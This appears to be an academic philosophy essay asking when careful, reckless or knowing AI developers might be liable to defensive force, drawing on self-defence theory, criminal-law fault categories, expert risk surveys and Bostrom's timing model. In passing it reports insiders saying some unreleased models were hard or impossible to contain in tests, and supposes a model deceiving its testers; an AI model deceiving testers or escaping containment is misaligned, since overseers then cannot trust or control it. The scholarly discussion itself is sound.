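The limit rises with the number of people in danger. In one of Bazargan's examples, a woman takes every reasonable precaution while transporting volatile materials, but an explosion now threatens 20 people. If she is 5 percent responsible, her share is equivalent to one death, and Bazargan accepts that she is liable to be killed. He expects Ferzan and the philosopher David Rodin to disagree, and notes that the calculation assumes we can add up harms to different people. On the same assumption, a careful AI developer could be liable to severe harm if her work endangered very large numbers of people, however little responsibility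 she had for it. Some readers will take that as a reason to reject the formula. The formula gives only a maximum, however. If locking a door is enough to prevent the disaster, she is liable to nothing worse, and if harming her would not avert it, Bazargan's account does not make her liable to any defensive harm.

Ferzan and Rodin think it is unfair to hold the driver liable when he has done everything he was morally required to do. Bazargan's main answer comes from the law of compensation. A hiker who is bleeding badly breaks into an empty cabin to get bandages. She acts permissibly, since her life is worth far more than a window, but she still owes the owner for the damage. Bazargan asks why blameless conduct should protect anyone from liability to defensive harm if permissible conduct doesn't protect the hiker from owing compensation.

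The obvious reply is that paying for a window is very different from being blown up. Bazargan responds with the example of someone who negligently injures both himself and another person. A court might make him pay for the other person's surgery even if he then couldn't afford his own, leaving him with lasting bodily harm. The example doesn't fit perfectly, because Bazargan calls him "nonculpable", but the 2014 article counts negligent wrongdoers as culpable. It works better against Alexander, who denies that negligence is culpable.

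Christie makes a more general response to a similar argument by Quong. Strict liability, the legal rule that makes people pay for damage even when they were not at fault, is one way societies can choose to regulate risky activities. It varies between countries, and nobody finds the variation morally offensive. People can also buy insurance against having to pay damages, whereas insurance against moral liability to defensive force makes little sense. So we can't infer from a rule about who pays afterwards whether someone has lost a right not to be harmed beforehand.

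I find Christie more persuasive here. Even Bazargan says the argument only removes some objections and doesn't establish that blameless people are liable. If Christie is right, our developer might owe compensation for a disaster she could not have prevented, even though she was not liable to force while she was causing it.

### The resident and the twin

The careful driver's harm is an accident, but in a case that McMahan and Quong both use, someone intends to kill and is mistaken about whom he is killing. A man's car breaks down on a stormy night, and he knocks at the nearest house to ask for a phone. He doesn't know that his identical twin, a notorious murderer, has escaped and is thought to be hiding nearby. The resident knows about the escape, and the authorities have told him that the murderer will almost certainly attack anyone he meets. He mistakes the visitor for the murderer and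 lunges at him with a knife.

The resident isn't culpable, because his belief is justified, so Ferzan and Alexander have to say that he isn't liable. Quong objects that this would forbid the twin to use force to save his own life. McMahan thinks most people would let the twin defend himself. He also concedes that, of all his examples, the resident may come closest to escaping liability, since it could be practically impossible for the resident to find out the truth in time. But unlike the man with the phone, the resident at least knows that he is threatening somebody.

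Alexander accepts that the resident isn't liable, but denies that the twin is therefore forbidden to fight back. The twin may be as innocent in fighting back as the resident is in attacking, in which case the conflict is a tragic one between two innocent people. A stranger who knew all the facts would have no more reason to help the twin than to help the resident, unless some other consideration favoured one side, such as the number of people on each.

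The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether the stranger should help the twin. If it seems obvious to you that he should, you have a reason to reject Alexander's view. Christie doubts that people have such clear intuitions about third parties, and also thinks the example is badly designed. Someone who knew that a killer was nearby would lock the door. Opening it and then lunging at an unarmed man because of his face seems rash, whatever Quong stipulates about the resident's beliefs. We may therefore think the resident liable because we can't help blaming him.

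In another of Quong's cases, soldiers attack civilians because someone has tricked them into believing the civilians are terrorists. Quong thinks peacekeepers should protect the civilians even if they have to kill more people than they save. Christie replies that the case doesn't show that the soldiers are liable, because many people think harming civilians is worse than harming soldiers, and because peacekeepers have a special duty to protect civilians.

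Bazargan reports that Ferzan gives another reason for not holding the resident liable. If the resident attacks, he gambles with someone else's life, but if he doesn't, he gambles with his own, and morality doesn't require him to err on the side of dying. Bazargan answers that risking your own life differs from shifting the risk onto a possibly innocent person. Christie objects to the comparison with gambling. A gambler fairly bears his losses because he was free not to play, but people who believe they are under attack can't avoid the choice without terrible consequences.

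Christie's point helps the resident much more than it helps the careful driver, who could have skipped the film he was going to see. It doesn't help the developer much either, since she could usually have worked on something else. A developer who reasonably believes that her system is needed to stop an attack already under way might be an exception, because she would be in something like the resident's position.

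### Quong's alternative

Quong uses his moral status account to distinguish the resident from the driver. As Christie clarifies it, a person is liable if his evidence makes his action permissible only by wrongly indicating that someone else lacks a right. The resident has evidence that the man at the door has lost his right not to be stabbed. The careful driver doesn't rely on pedestrians having lost any rights, so he isn't liable.

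Alexander rejects the distinction. In his example, Alice is driving a sick passenger to hospital along a narrow mountain road, and a body is blocking the way. She can't move it and is 99.99 percent sure that it is a corpse, so she decides to drive over it. But the person is alive. Alice is relying on the body having no rights, much as the resident relies on his visitor having forfeited his. Alexander can't see why a mistake about whether someone has forfeited his rights should make a person liable if a mistake about whether someone is alive does not.

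Christie objects that Quong's account exempts some wicked people from liability. In one example, Albert hates Betty. His evidence indicates that diverting a trolley towards her would save five people, but he ignores this and diverts it only to kill her. The five were never in danger. Albert's evidence made his action permissible without suggesting that Betty lacked any rights, so he isn't liable on Quong's account. Ferzan and Alexander can say that he is, which seems right.

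Quong's account gives the same result for our careful developer as Ferzan's and Alexander's. The developer's evidence indicates that the risk to other people is small and would be worth taking even if they all kept their rights, so she is not liable. She would be liable if the project was permissible on her evidence only because the people it endangered seemed to have consented, when they had not. On Quong's account, that kind of mistake makes people liable, however reasonable it is.

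### Sliding scales and thresholds

Quong also argues that the culpability view faces a dilemma because culpability comes in degrees. If less culpable aggressors are liable to less harm, then when two people pose the same danger to you, you may have to use less force against the less culpable one, and perhaps die as a result. The alternative is that everyone above some threshold of culpability is equally liable. If the threshold is low, a slightly culpable person is liable to as much harm as the worst murderer. If it is high, two people who differ only slightly in culpability can be liable to very different amounts of harm.

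Alexander isn't troubled by either option. If there are limits on how much force you may use against culpable people, he sees no reason they shouldn't depend on how culpable those people are. The limits might instead be coarse, in which case a threshold would make sense.

One of his examples supports him. Doris is about to slap a man whose skull is so fragile that the slap has a 1 percent chance of killing him. He has warned her, but she doesn't believe him. The danger to him is slightly greater than the danger that Deborah, with her bin of guns, poses to her victim. But Deborah knows she might kill someone, and Doris doesn't. Many people would hesitate to say that killing Doris was justified, even if they excused a frightened man for doing it.

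Bazargan suggests a way to make the sliding scale less restrictive. In an example of Quong's, Carl threatens to break Albert's legs unless Albert cuts off Betty's. Albert is less culpable than Carl, and Quong thinks the sliding scale would wrongly forbid killing Albert to save Betty's legs. Bazargan replies that this assumes even a fully culpable person can be liable to nothing worse than death. If there are worse fates than death, Albert may be liable to be killed and still be liable to less than Carl.

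Christie defends the culpability view against another objection, which concerns people who act under threats. In Quong's case, terrorists will torture and kill a man's son unless he kills ten innocent officials. Quong thinks we can't blame the father but that he is obviously liable. Christie suggests that the father may be blameworthy, even if those of us who would have done the same are in no position to blame him. Christie also points out that criminal law doesn't usually accept such threats as a defence to murder. But Alexander, who also holds the culpability view, can't give this reply, because he counts aggressors who act under sufficiently serious threats as innocent.

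The careful developer isn't culpable, so Quong's dilemma doesn't arise for her. It would arise if she had consciously skipped one minor test that she knew she should run. On a sliding scale, she would be liable to a small amount of harm. With a high threshold, she would be liable to none, and with a low one, she would be as liable as a developer who had knowingly ignored every warning.

### Would too many people be liable?

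The objection so far has been that the culpability view protects too many people. McMahan's case of the failed attacker used as a shield raised the opposite worry, that the view could make too many people liable unless it specifies what a person must be culpable *for*.

The natural requirement, that a person be culpable for a threat, would leave out the woman whose revolver turned out to have an empty chamber. If we include her by counting culpable attempts, McMahan sees no principled way to exclude someone who would have made an attempt but noticed that his gun was empty. It also becomes unclear for what purposes we may harm such people. McMahan wonders what would prevent us from taking a failed murderer's organs for transplants if we may use him as a shield.

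Ferzan's later conditions cover the woman with the revolver, because she knows that she looks like a killer. They apply less easily to a hidden sniper whose gun, unknown to him, is empty. His victim doesn't need to kill him to survive, and he isn't aware of giving anyone the impression of an attack, so he seems to meet neither condition. Alexander avoids this problem by making the sniper's own intentions and beliefs decisive.

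McMahan's preferred solution is to require an actual threat, which puts him at odds with Alexander about AI developers. Suppose our careful developer's system will in fact kill people, while a reckless developer believes her system poses an unjustifiable danger but it is in fact harmless. On Alexander's account, only the reckless developer is a culpable aggressor. If McMahan is right that causing a threat is necessary, only the careful developer is liable.

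Someone deciding whether to intervene may not be able to tell a culpable threat from an innocent one. McMahan illustrates this with a version of the revolver case in which a villain has convinced the woman holding the gun that it contains only a blank and that she is taking part in a psychology experiment. The man she is aiming at sees exactly what he would see if she were playing Russian roulette with his life. McMahan argues that the law must give him the same advice in both cases, but on Ferzan's 2005 account only one of the killings would be justified. Christie admits that defenders can't always know whether someone is culpable, but replies that Quong's account is no better, since they can't always know what evidence the other person has either.

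Suppose the careful developer once defrauded an investor, in a matter unrelated to her system, and was never caught. On Ferzan's account, the fraud has no bearing on whether anyone may stop the launch by force. Alexander would let people use unpunished wrongdoers to protect others, so he would have to allow that the fraud could justify locking her up for the day, if she deserves at least that much punishment, even though she is innocent of the danger her system poses.

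## Purpose, knowledge and awareness of risk in frontier AI work

On Ferzan's and Alexander's accounts, whether a developer loses her right not to be locked up depends on what she believes and wants. A reckless developer may lose it, but a careful one keeps it even if her system is about to kill people. Criminal lawyers have long distinguished such states of mind, and American writers mostly use the list in section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, a set of draft statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have partly copied.

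### Four degrees of fault

The code's list is purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. LawShelf, a legal education site, illustrates the difference between purpose and knowledge with one crime. Wilma wants Fred and Betty dead, and her bomb kills all one hundred people on their plane. She kills Fred and Betty *purposely*, because their deaths are her conscious object. She isn't trying to kill the other ninety-eight, but she is practically certain that the bomb will kill them, so she kills them *knowingly*.

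A driver who takes a blind bend much too fast, aware that another car may be coming, is *reckless*. For *negligence*, Alexander and Ferzan give the example of Sam and Ruth, who start running a bath for their small child and go downstairs to greet some dinner guests, meaning to come back in good time. They become so absorbed in impressing the guests that they forget the child until it is too late. (For both recklessness and negligence, the code requires a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, so it ignores small lapses.)

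Awareness of the risk separates the speeding driver from Sam and Ruth. Greenberg (2023) notes in *Awareness and the Recklessness/Negligence Distinction* that many serious crimes require at least recklessness, so negligence is not enough to commit them. Ferzan also draws the line for culpable aggressors between recklessness and negligence.

### Four kinds of fault or one?

In *Crime and Culpability* (2009), to which Stephen Morse contributed, Alexander and Ferzan argue that the code's list is longer than it needs to be, because purpose and knowledge are special cases of consciously taking an unjustified risk. In his review, *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, Simons (2010) explains that their version of recklessness combines two scales, how likely the agent thinks the harm is and how good his reasons are for risking it. Knowledge is the top of the first scale, where the agent is almost certain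 that the harm will happen. Purpose is near the bad end of the second, because wanting someone dead is normally one of the worst reasons for endangering him. If the agent endangers several people or interests at once, we add up the risks he believes he is imposing.

The code's requirement that a risk be *substantial* then becomes unnecessary. The book's chapter on the subject, *The Essence of Culpability* (2009), argues that whether a risk is substantial is not a separate question from whether it is justifiable. Someone can be reckless in taking a tiny risk for a bad enough reason, or justified in taking a large one if enough depends on it. So an AI developer who thought the chance of disaster was only one in ten thousand would still need a good enough reason to justify taking that risk.

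Alexander and Ferzan (2018), in *Moral Ignorance*, describe the underlying fault as insufficient concern for other people's interests, which a person can show even toward someone she is fond of. In one of their examples, Darla plays Russian roulette with Abe, whose death would devastate her. She is still culpable, because she chose to gamble with his life. A developer who loves her children could likewise be reckless with their lives.

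Simons admires the theory but doubts that one kind of fault can replace three. Suppose Kim and Larry each want to kill someone. Larry fires at point-blank range and expects to succeed. Kim fires from across the room because she wants a challenge, and thinks she has a 30 percent chance of succeeding. It is hard to believe that Kim is much less culpable than Larry. Their purpose seems to make the difference in probability matter little, which we wouldn't expect if purpose and probability simply traded off against each other.

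Simons also borrows an example from the legal scholar Leo Katz, about someone speeding to hospital. Knowingly killing one pedestrian to save five passengers seems worse than taking a 20 percent risk of killing one pedestrian to save one passenger, even though the ratio of expected lives saved to lives lost is five to one in both cases. If Simons is right, certainty makes a killing disproportionately harder to justify, so a developer who was certain that her system would kill a million people and save five million would be in a worse moral position than one who saw a 20 percent chance of killing a million and expected to save a million.

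*Reluctant Wrongdoing, Intentional Wrongdoing* questions whether harming someone intentionally should always carry more criminal liability than consciously risking the same harm. Someone who kills intentionally but with great reluctance may care more about his victim than someone who endangers others without hesitation.

Recklessness is enough to make a developer a culpable aggressor on both Ferzan's definition and Alexander's. This dispute therefore matters less for whether she is one than for how culpable she is and how much it would take to justify what she is doing, since purpose and knowledge affect both.

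### Wanting people dead

Few AI developers want to hurt anybody. One who did might train a model to design a pathogen to cause a massacre, or build the most powerful system he can because he thinks the universe would be better off without people. He acts purposely even if he expects to fail, since purpose depends on what he is trying to bring about.

Wanting AI to *replace* humanity is more ambiguous. A developer might hope that machines will eventually inherit the world. If he imagines that people will freely choose to have fewer children, and that the last of them will die old and contented, he isn't aiming at anyone's death, though his plan may be wrong in other ways. If he expects the machines to take over by force and regards the deaths as a regrettable side effect, he acts knowingly, as Wilma did toward the other ninety-eight passengers. If he thinks violence is merely possible, he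 acts recklessly. He acts purposely only if the deaths are his goal or his chosen means of achieving it.

A purpose can also be conditional. Suppose a developer plans to use AI to seize a country and to have his systems kill anyone who resists, though he hopes nobody will. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a conditional purpose still counts as a purpose unless the condition removes the harm the law is meant to prevent. The condition that someone resists plainly doesn't remove that harm.

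Asking what each would count as failure helps to distinguish these people from a developer who merely accepts a risk. The man with the pathogen has failed if nobody dies. A developer who accepts a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in order to cure cancer has succeeded if she gets her cure and no catastrophe occurs. Samuel Marks, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, says companies keep building systems that their own staff fear because of commercial pressure and worry about "less responsible" competitors (Fortune, 2026). People who act on these motives are tolerating a danger, perhaps with extreme recklessness, but they are not trying to kill anyone.

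### Knowing that people will die

Someone can know that her work is dangerous without knowingly killing anyone. A man who plays Russian roulette with a six-shooter pointed at someone else's head knows there is a one in six chance of death. That makes him reckless, but to kill knowingly he would have to be practically certain that his victim would die. Similarly, a developer who is sure that her project carries a 10 percent risk of extinction is certain only of the risk. If nothing justifies running it, she is reckless about extinction.

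The code requires less certainty for knowledge of existing facts than for knowledge of results. A person counts as knowing a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it is true, unless he actually believes that it isn't. Suppose a developer thinks it 80 percent likely that her finished model is deceiving the people who test it. She would probably count as knowing that it is deceiving them, but not as knowingly causing any deaths that follow. On Alexander and Ferzan's theory, whether she counts as knowing hardly matters, because 80 percent is already close to the top of the scale.

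Anyone who releases a product to hundreds of millions of people can be practically certain that some of them will come to harm through it, if only by following bad medical advice. Taken literally, the code's definition of knowledge would cover this statistical certainty, but it would also cover building cars or digging a long tunnel. We don't normally regard tunnel builders as killers, because the benefits of a tunnel can justify the loss of a few unidentified lives.

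Alexander and Ferzan suggest that it may matter whether the victims are identifiable. In their example, Sam lives beside the tunnel site and can't be moved, and he has a rare condition that means the jackhammers will eventually kill him. They think the tunnel's benefits might justify several statistical deaths but not the killing of Sam. If so, an AI company's staff might be justified in releasing a chatbot that will predictably harm a few unknown users, but not in carrying on unchanged once they learn which user is in danger.

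In the tunnel example, each person bears only a small part of the risk, and most of them will end up better off. Neither is true of extinction, where either nobody dies or everybody does, including all the people who were supposed to benefit.

Suppose a developer believes that building a system like hers will kill everyone, and she builds it anyway. If she is practically certain that her own project will do it, she is knowingly killing everyone. Given her beliefs, it is hard to think of anything that could justify this. On Alexander's account, she became a culpable aggressor when she decided to go ahead. Expecting to die as well doesn't make her less culpable. Simons remarks that a terrorist who expects to die in his own attack still deserves serious punishment.

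A developer who talks this way may, however, believe that a rival will build the same system in a few months if she doesn't. She would still be acting knowingly, because killing a man who would otherwise have died next month is still killing him. But if she is right about the rival, stopping her alone would save nobody for long, which affects whether anyone may use force against her.

A developer may instead believe that everyone will die unless somebody learns to control such systems, and that she can learn how only by building them. In that case she isn't practically certain that her work will kill anyone. She thinks that it might, but also that it might save everyone, so she is taking a risk, and any fault of hers is recklessness. She also may not believe what she says. If she says that we'll all be dead by 2030 but pays as much as she can into a pension, she may still have doubts.

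### What developers say they believe

If purpose and practical certainty are rare, most developers who are culpable for catastrophic risk will be culpable through recklessness, which requires awareness of the risk. Plenty of evidence shows that people in the field, as a group, are aware of *some* risk.

More than half of the AI researchers in the newest survey, which Sandle (2026) describes in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The best-known estimates of the risk itself come from a survey that 2,778 researchers answered in 2023, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). One question was how likely progress in AI is to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of our species. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public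 Event* (2026), which reused the question, reports that 1,321 researchers answered it in the original survey, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey adds that differently worded versions gave similar results, although one had a median of 10 percent.

Newer figures are hard to compare with these because the questions differ. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports on a panel of AI experts surveyed in May and June 2026, who estimated the chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of the people alive within a five-year period. Assuming rapid AI progress up to 2030, the median estimates were 1 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. Assuming slow progress, they were 0.08, 1 and 2 percent.

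*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sounds much more alarming, but it counts a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic even if nobody dies. In its late 2025 study, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 on current trends.

Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers "What worries you most about AI?", Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Only about 3 percent named a threat to human existence, and around 11 percent named malicious use. This is consistent with the 2023 survey, because a person can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry more about misinformation. But it suggests that extinction is not foremost in most researchers' minds, which matters because recklessness depends on what people are conscious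 of.

Many of the people in these surveys don't build frontier systems, but leaders of the laboratories that do have also spoken about the risk. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* names three who signed the 2023 statement on extinction: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement contained no probability, so it shows only that the signers took the risk seriously at the time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei as predicting a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". More recent remarks convey alarm without a number. In 2025 Altman compared the effort to build superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project, and in January 2026 Amodei wrote that "humanity needs to wake up".

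In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, agreed with him and put the chance above 10 percent within ten years. Marks added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda of DeepMind, who put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high".

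Others have given higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) records an estimate of about 50 percent, with no time limit, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the chance at 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

It is unclear how far to trust public statements like these. Critics told Axios that the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would favour them. Coxon says that executives instead play down in public the fears they express in private. His resignation is at least some evidence that he meant it.

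### Doubts about releasing a model

The most recent evidence concerns particular models. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said that many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely. OpenAI responded that it has adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back even if that puts it at a disadvantage.

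Having such doubts doesn't by itself make an employee reckless. If she thinks releasing the model would be dangerous and argues for keeping it inside the company, she does not intend the release. She is more at fault if she prepares the release anyway because her managers want it.

Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out to Mills that keeping a model inside the company may also be dangerous. Some of Mills's sources said the newest models had been difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and some insiders want training to stop altogether.

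In *Crime and Culpability*, Alexander and Ferzan discuss a driver who takes a blind bend at high speed, confident that he can stop in time. They think he deserves no punishment, because he doesn't believe he has let loose any risk that he can't control. But if he recognises even a small chance that he won't be able to stop, he has already imposed a risk on others. By the same reasoning, an engineer who continues to train a model, certain that her company can contain it, imposes no risk as she sees it. If she thinks the containment will *probably* hold, she does impose a risk and needs a justification for it.

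### From the field to one person

We cannot infer from these figures what any particular developer believes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) finds that individual estimates range from effectively zero to near certainty. In the 2023 survey, at least half of those who answered the question gave 5 percent or less, and a minority with much higher estimates pulled up the mean. An engineer whose colleagues' estimates average 16 percent may herself think there is no risk. Even if senior staff usually worry more, any one of them may be an exception.

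A fault-based account can't fill this gap by assuming that she shares the average view, because that would make her liable for what other people think. Hearing a colleague's estimate doesn't make her believe it either, although dismissing it may be unreasonable. At most, the averages give an outsider a reason to find out what she thinks.

A researcher's own estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction is not enough to show that she meets Alexander's definition, which concerns the risks that a person believes her *own act* would impose. People who put that chance at 10 percent are usually talking about AI as a whole. Suppose two researchers both give that figure. One thinks her laboratory's work has raised it from 9 percent, which amounts to 80 million more expected deaths in a population of about eight billion. The other thinks the figure would be 11 percent without her laboratory's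 safety research. Only the first believes that her laboratory is increasing the risk, though both would give the same answer to a survey.

The second researcher may still impose a risk, because a person can contribute to a danger without increasing it overall, like the man who pours a surplus litre of water into the bathtub. If she thinks her laboratory's system might be the one that kills everyone, she believes she is helping to impose that risk, and the lives she expects to save through her research are among her reasons for imposing it. Judging her would require knowing both beliefs, and no survey includes questions about them.

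### A vague sense of danger

Many people never form such definite beliefs. An engineer hurrying a model towards release may feel that it's "a bit risky" and never ask herself what could go wrong. Ferzan's article *Opaque Recklessness* (2001) is about people like this, who know that what they are doing is risky but don't think through why. If recklessness required them to have a specific harm in mind, they might escape responsibility altogether. Ferzan argues that they are culpable because they chose to do something they knew was dangerous. But she also worries that the law treats them as if they had thought the danger through, and so as more culpable than they are.

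Alexander and Ferzan return to the problem in their book. A driver, whom Simons calls Red, runs a red light with a vague awareness that this is dangerous. If she thought about it for a second, she would realise that she might hit a pedestrian. Alexander and Ferzan hold that she is already "preconsciously" aware of that risk. When she thinks "this is dangerous", she must mean something by it, and she means whatever she would honestly say if asked.

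Simons compares Red with Green, who looks away from the road for a couple of seconds to change a CD. Like Red, Green would recognise the danger if he thought for a moment, but he seems merely negligent. Alexander and Ferzan can reply that the thought of danger was part of Red's decision but not Green's. Simons isn't satisfied with this, because Red may have thought only "I shouldn't do this", on the grounds that it is against the rules, and Green may have felt a twinge of guilt as he reached for the CD.

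There may also be no fact about what Red had in mind, such as whether she was uneasy about killing a pedestrian or about denting a parked car. Simons points out that on Alexander and Ferzan's approach, the answer could make the difference between a fine and life in prison.

This objection is even more serious for AI. The engineer's unease might be about an embarrassing news story, a leak of customers' data or a pandemic. If, when asked, she would say she was worried about the news story, she isn't reckless about anybody's life, however dangerous the model is. She may also be unable to say what worries her. Red knows what a car crash is like, but nobody has seen an AI system cause a catastrophe that kills millions. If the most the engineer could say is that the release "just seems like a bad idea", it is difficult to see how she could be liable to much more than a delay while somebody checks.

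A different engineer might once have said in a survey that AI has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, and then never thought about it at work. She has a definite belief, but it plays no part in her decisions, so in that respect she resembles Green. But Sam and Ruth forgot about the bath for part of an evening, and it would be much harder to forget for years that your own job might help to kill everyone.

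A little questioning also makes a vague worry specific. If a colleague asks the first engineer what is bothering her, and she says the model could help someone make a pathogen, she is now aware of a specific risk. If she carries on, she needs a reason that justifies doing so. A written risk assessment before every release would have the same effect on everyone who had to fill it in honestly, and some people might prefer not to write one for that reason.

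## When is a known catastrophic risk unjustified?

A developer who knows that releasing her model could help someone make a pathogen is reckless only if nothing justifies taking that risk. Surgeons, ambulance drivers and tunnel builders all knowingly endanger people, and most of them do nothing wrong. Developers who admit that their work is dangerous may defend it by citing its benefits, less careful rivals, or their own small part in it. To assess these defences, we have to separate what a developer believes about the facts from what would justify the risk if those beliefs were true.

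### The agent's facts, but not his standard

Alexander's test takes the facts and probabilities from the agent, but the agent has no special authority over whether they would justify the risk.

Two of Alexander's drivers illustrate this. One is speeding down a narrow road and looks reckless, but he is rushing a very ill passenger to hospital. The other, Don, is speeding to make his tee time at the golf course. Even if both think they are equally likely to hit someone, only Don is reckless. Suppose a third driver wrongly believes that his drunk passenger is dying. He isn't culpable, because the risk would be justified if the facts were as he thinks. A fourth has no passenger and sincerely believes that a round of golf is worth endangering strangers for. He is culpable, because his mistake is about morality.

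Alexander's definition uses the word "unjustifiable" but doesn't explain what makes a risk unjustifiable. Two people who accept the definition can still disagree about who is culpable because they disagree about which risks are justifiable. This disagreement matters much more for AI developers than for golfers.

### Deborah's gun again

Deborah, with her one loaded six-shooter among twenty guns, has a 1 in 120 chance of shooting her victim if she pulls the trigger (1/20 × 1/6). If she is 90 percent likely to go through with it, his risk is 0.9 × 1/120, which is 0.75 percent, or about 1 in 133. (Alexander's draft has 1 in 132, perhaps from adding a tenth to 120 instead of dividing by 0.9.)

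The 90 percent matters to anyone deciding whether to stop her, but it doesn't make her less culpable, because she intends to pull the trigger and believes that doing so would impose a 1 in 120 risk.

The risk is unjustified because her only reason for imposing it is her own amusement. If a kidnapper were going to shoot five hostages unless she pulled the trigger once, many people would think she may do so, although the danger to her victim would be the same. The hospital driver's risk is even easier to justify. If his speeding creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a pedestrian and raises his passenger's chance of survival by 10 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved is a thousand times the expected number lost.

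### Eighty thousand expected deaths

Suppose Martin, an engineer at an AI laboratory, thinks his work raises the chance of AI killing all 8 billion people by 1 in 100,000. Multiplying the two numbers gives 80,000 expected deaths. This is an average, not a forecast, because Martin thinks his work will almost certainly kill nobody but has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to everyone's death.

Martin imposes about 1/830 as much risk on each person as Deborah imposes on her victim. But he endangers everybody rather than one person, so his expected death toll is nearly ten million times hers. Alexander and Ferzan add up the risks that someone imposes on different people, so on their account Martin needs a very strong justification. If his only reasons are an interesting job and a good salary, he is reckless.

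In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström does a similar calculation for the release of a single AI model and finds that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He gives this figure serious weight but doesn't treat it as decisive, because decision theorists disagree about whether we should multiply tiny probabilities by enormous harms. If we always did, a tiny chance of a vast disaster could outweigh everything else we care about. Still, 1 in 100,000 hardly seems small enough to ignore, since people fasten their seat belts for journeys on which the chance of a fatal crash is much lower.

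Martin's case looks different if we change only what he believes about the difference he makes. If he thinks his laboratory would do exactly the same things without him, the expected number of extra deaths is zero, and on the face of it he has nothing to justify. If he thinks his work *lowers* the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, he expects to save 80,000 lives.

If he is right, he also lowers each person's own chance of being killed by AI, rather than moving the danger from some people to others, as someone does who turns a trolley away from five people and towards one. Nobody seems to have grounds for complaint, so he isn't reckless on any plausible moral theory. On Alexander's account, he isn't reckless even if he is wrong about the facts.

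Martin may well be unsure whether he lowers or raises the risk. If he thinks it 60 percent likely that he lowers it by 1 in 100,000 and 40 percent likely that he raises it by the same amount, he expects to save 16,000 lives on balance. If the percentages are swapped, he expects a net loss of 16,000 lives. Nobody can measure beliefs that finely, and Martin might not know which estimate is his. When someone's estimate of his own effect is this close to zero, the test may give a definite answer in theory that nobody could use in practice.

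### Are the benefits worth it?

Martin might accept that he is adding to the danger and reply that the benefits are worth it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) gives the most detailed argument of this kind in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He thinks that developing superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities, is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, everyone now alive will die anyway, and superintelligence might cure all diseases and reverse ageing.

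In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If it succeeds, they die only at the rate that healthy 20-year-olds do now, which gives them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 percent.

That model compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety research makes the technology less dangerous. The best time to wait is

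*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the risk of launching today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are people's death rates before and after a successful launch. When the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero. Suppose that launching today carries a 50 percent risk, and that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. With Bostrom's death rates, the best wait is a little over nine years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 19 percent. If the risk starts at 10 percent, it is best not to wait at all.

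After adding further complications, Bostrom suggests moving quickly until the technology exists and then perhaps pausing briefly before deploying it fully. He also says his analysis alone doesn't imply any particular policy.

How much this argument helps Martin depends on which of its premises are factual. Whether superintelligence would let people live for centuries is a factual question, so if Martin sincerely believes it would, we accept that belief when applying Alexander's test, however optimistic it is. The belief greatly raises the break-even risk, which would fall from 97 percent to 33 percent if success gave people an average of 60 years to live instead of 1,400.

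Other premises are moral, and believing them helps Martin's case only if they are true. One is that only people who already exist matter. Bostrom assumes this for the purposes of the paper and leaves future generations for later work. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticises him for this omission. He also criticises Bostrom for focusing on how long and how well people live, since people care about other things too, including what happens after they die. If it matters much that extinction would prevent all future generations, the acceptable risk is far lower.

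Another moral premise is that a gamble is worth taking if it raises average life expectancy. Bostrom himself notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, and some of his later models allow for this reluctance.

An average also doesn't show who gains. Suppose success would leave everyone with 60 years to live. An 80-year-old who would otherwise live eight more years gains life expectancy as long as the risk is below 87 percent. A 20-year-old who already expects another 60 years gains no time, so any risk is too much for her unless success would also make those years better.

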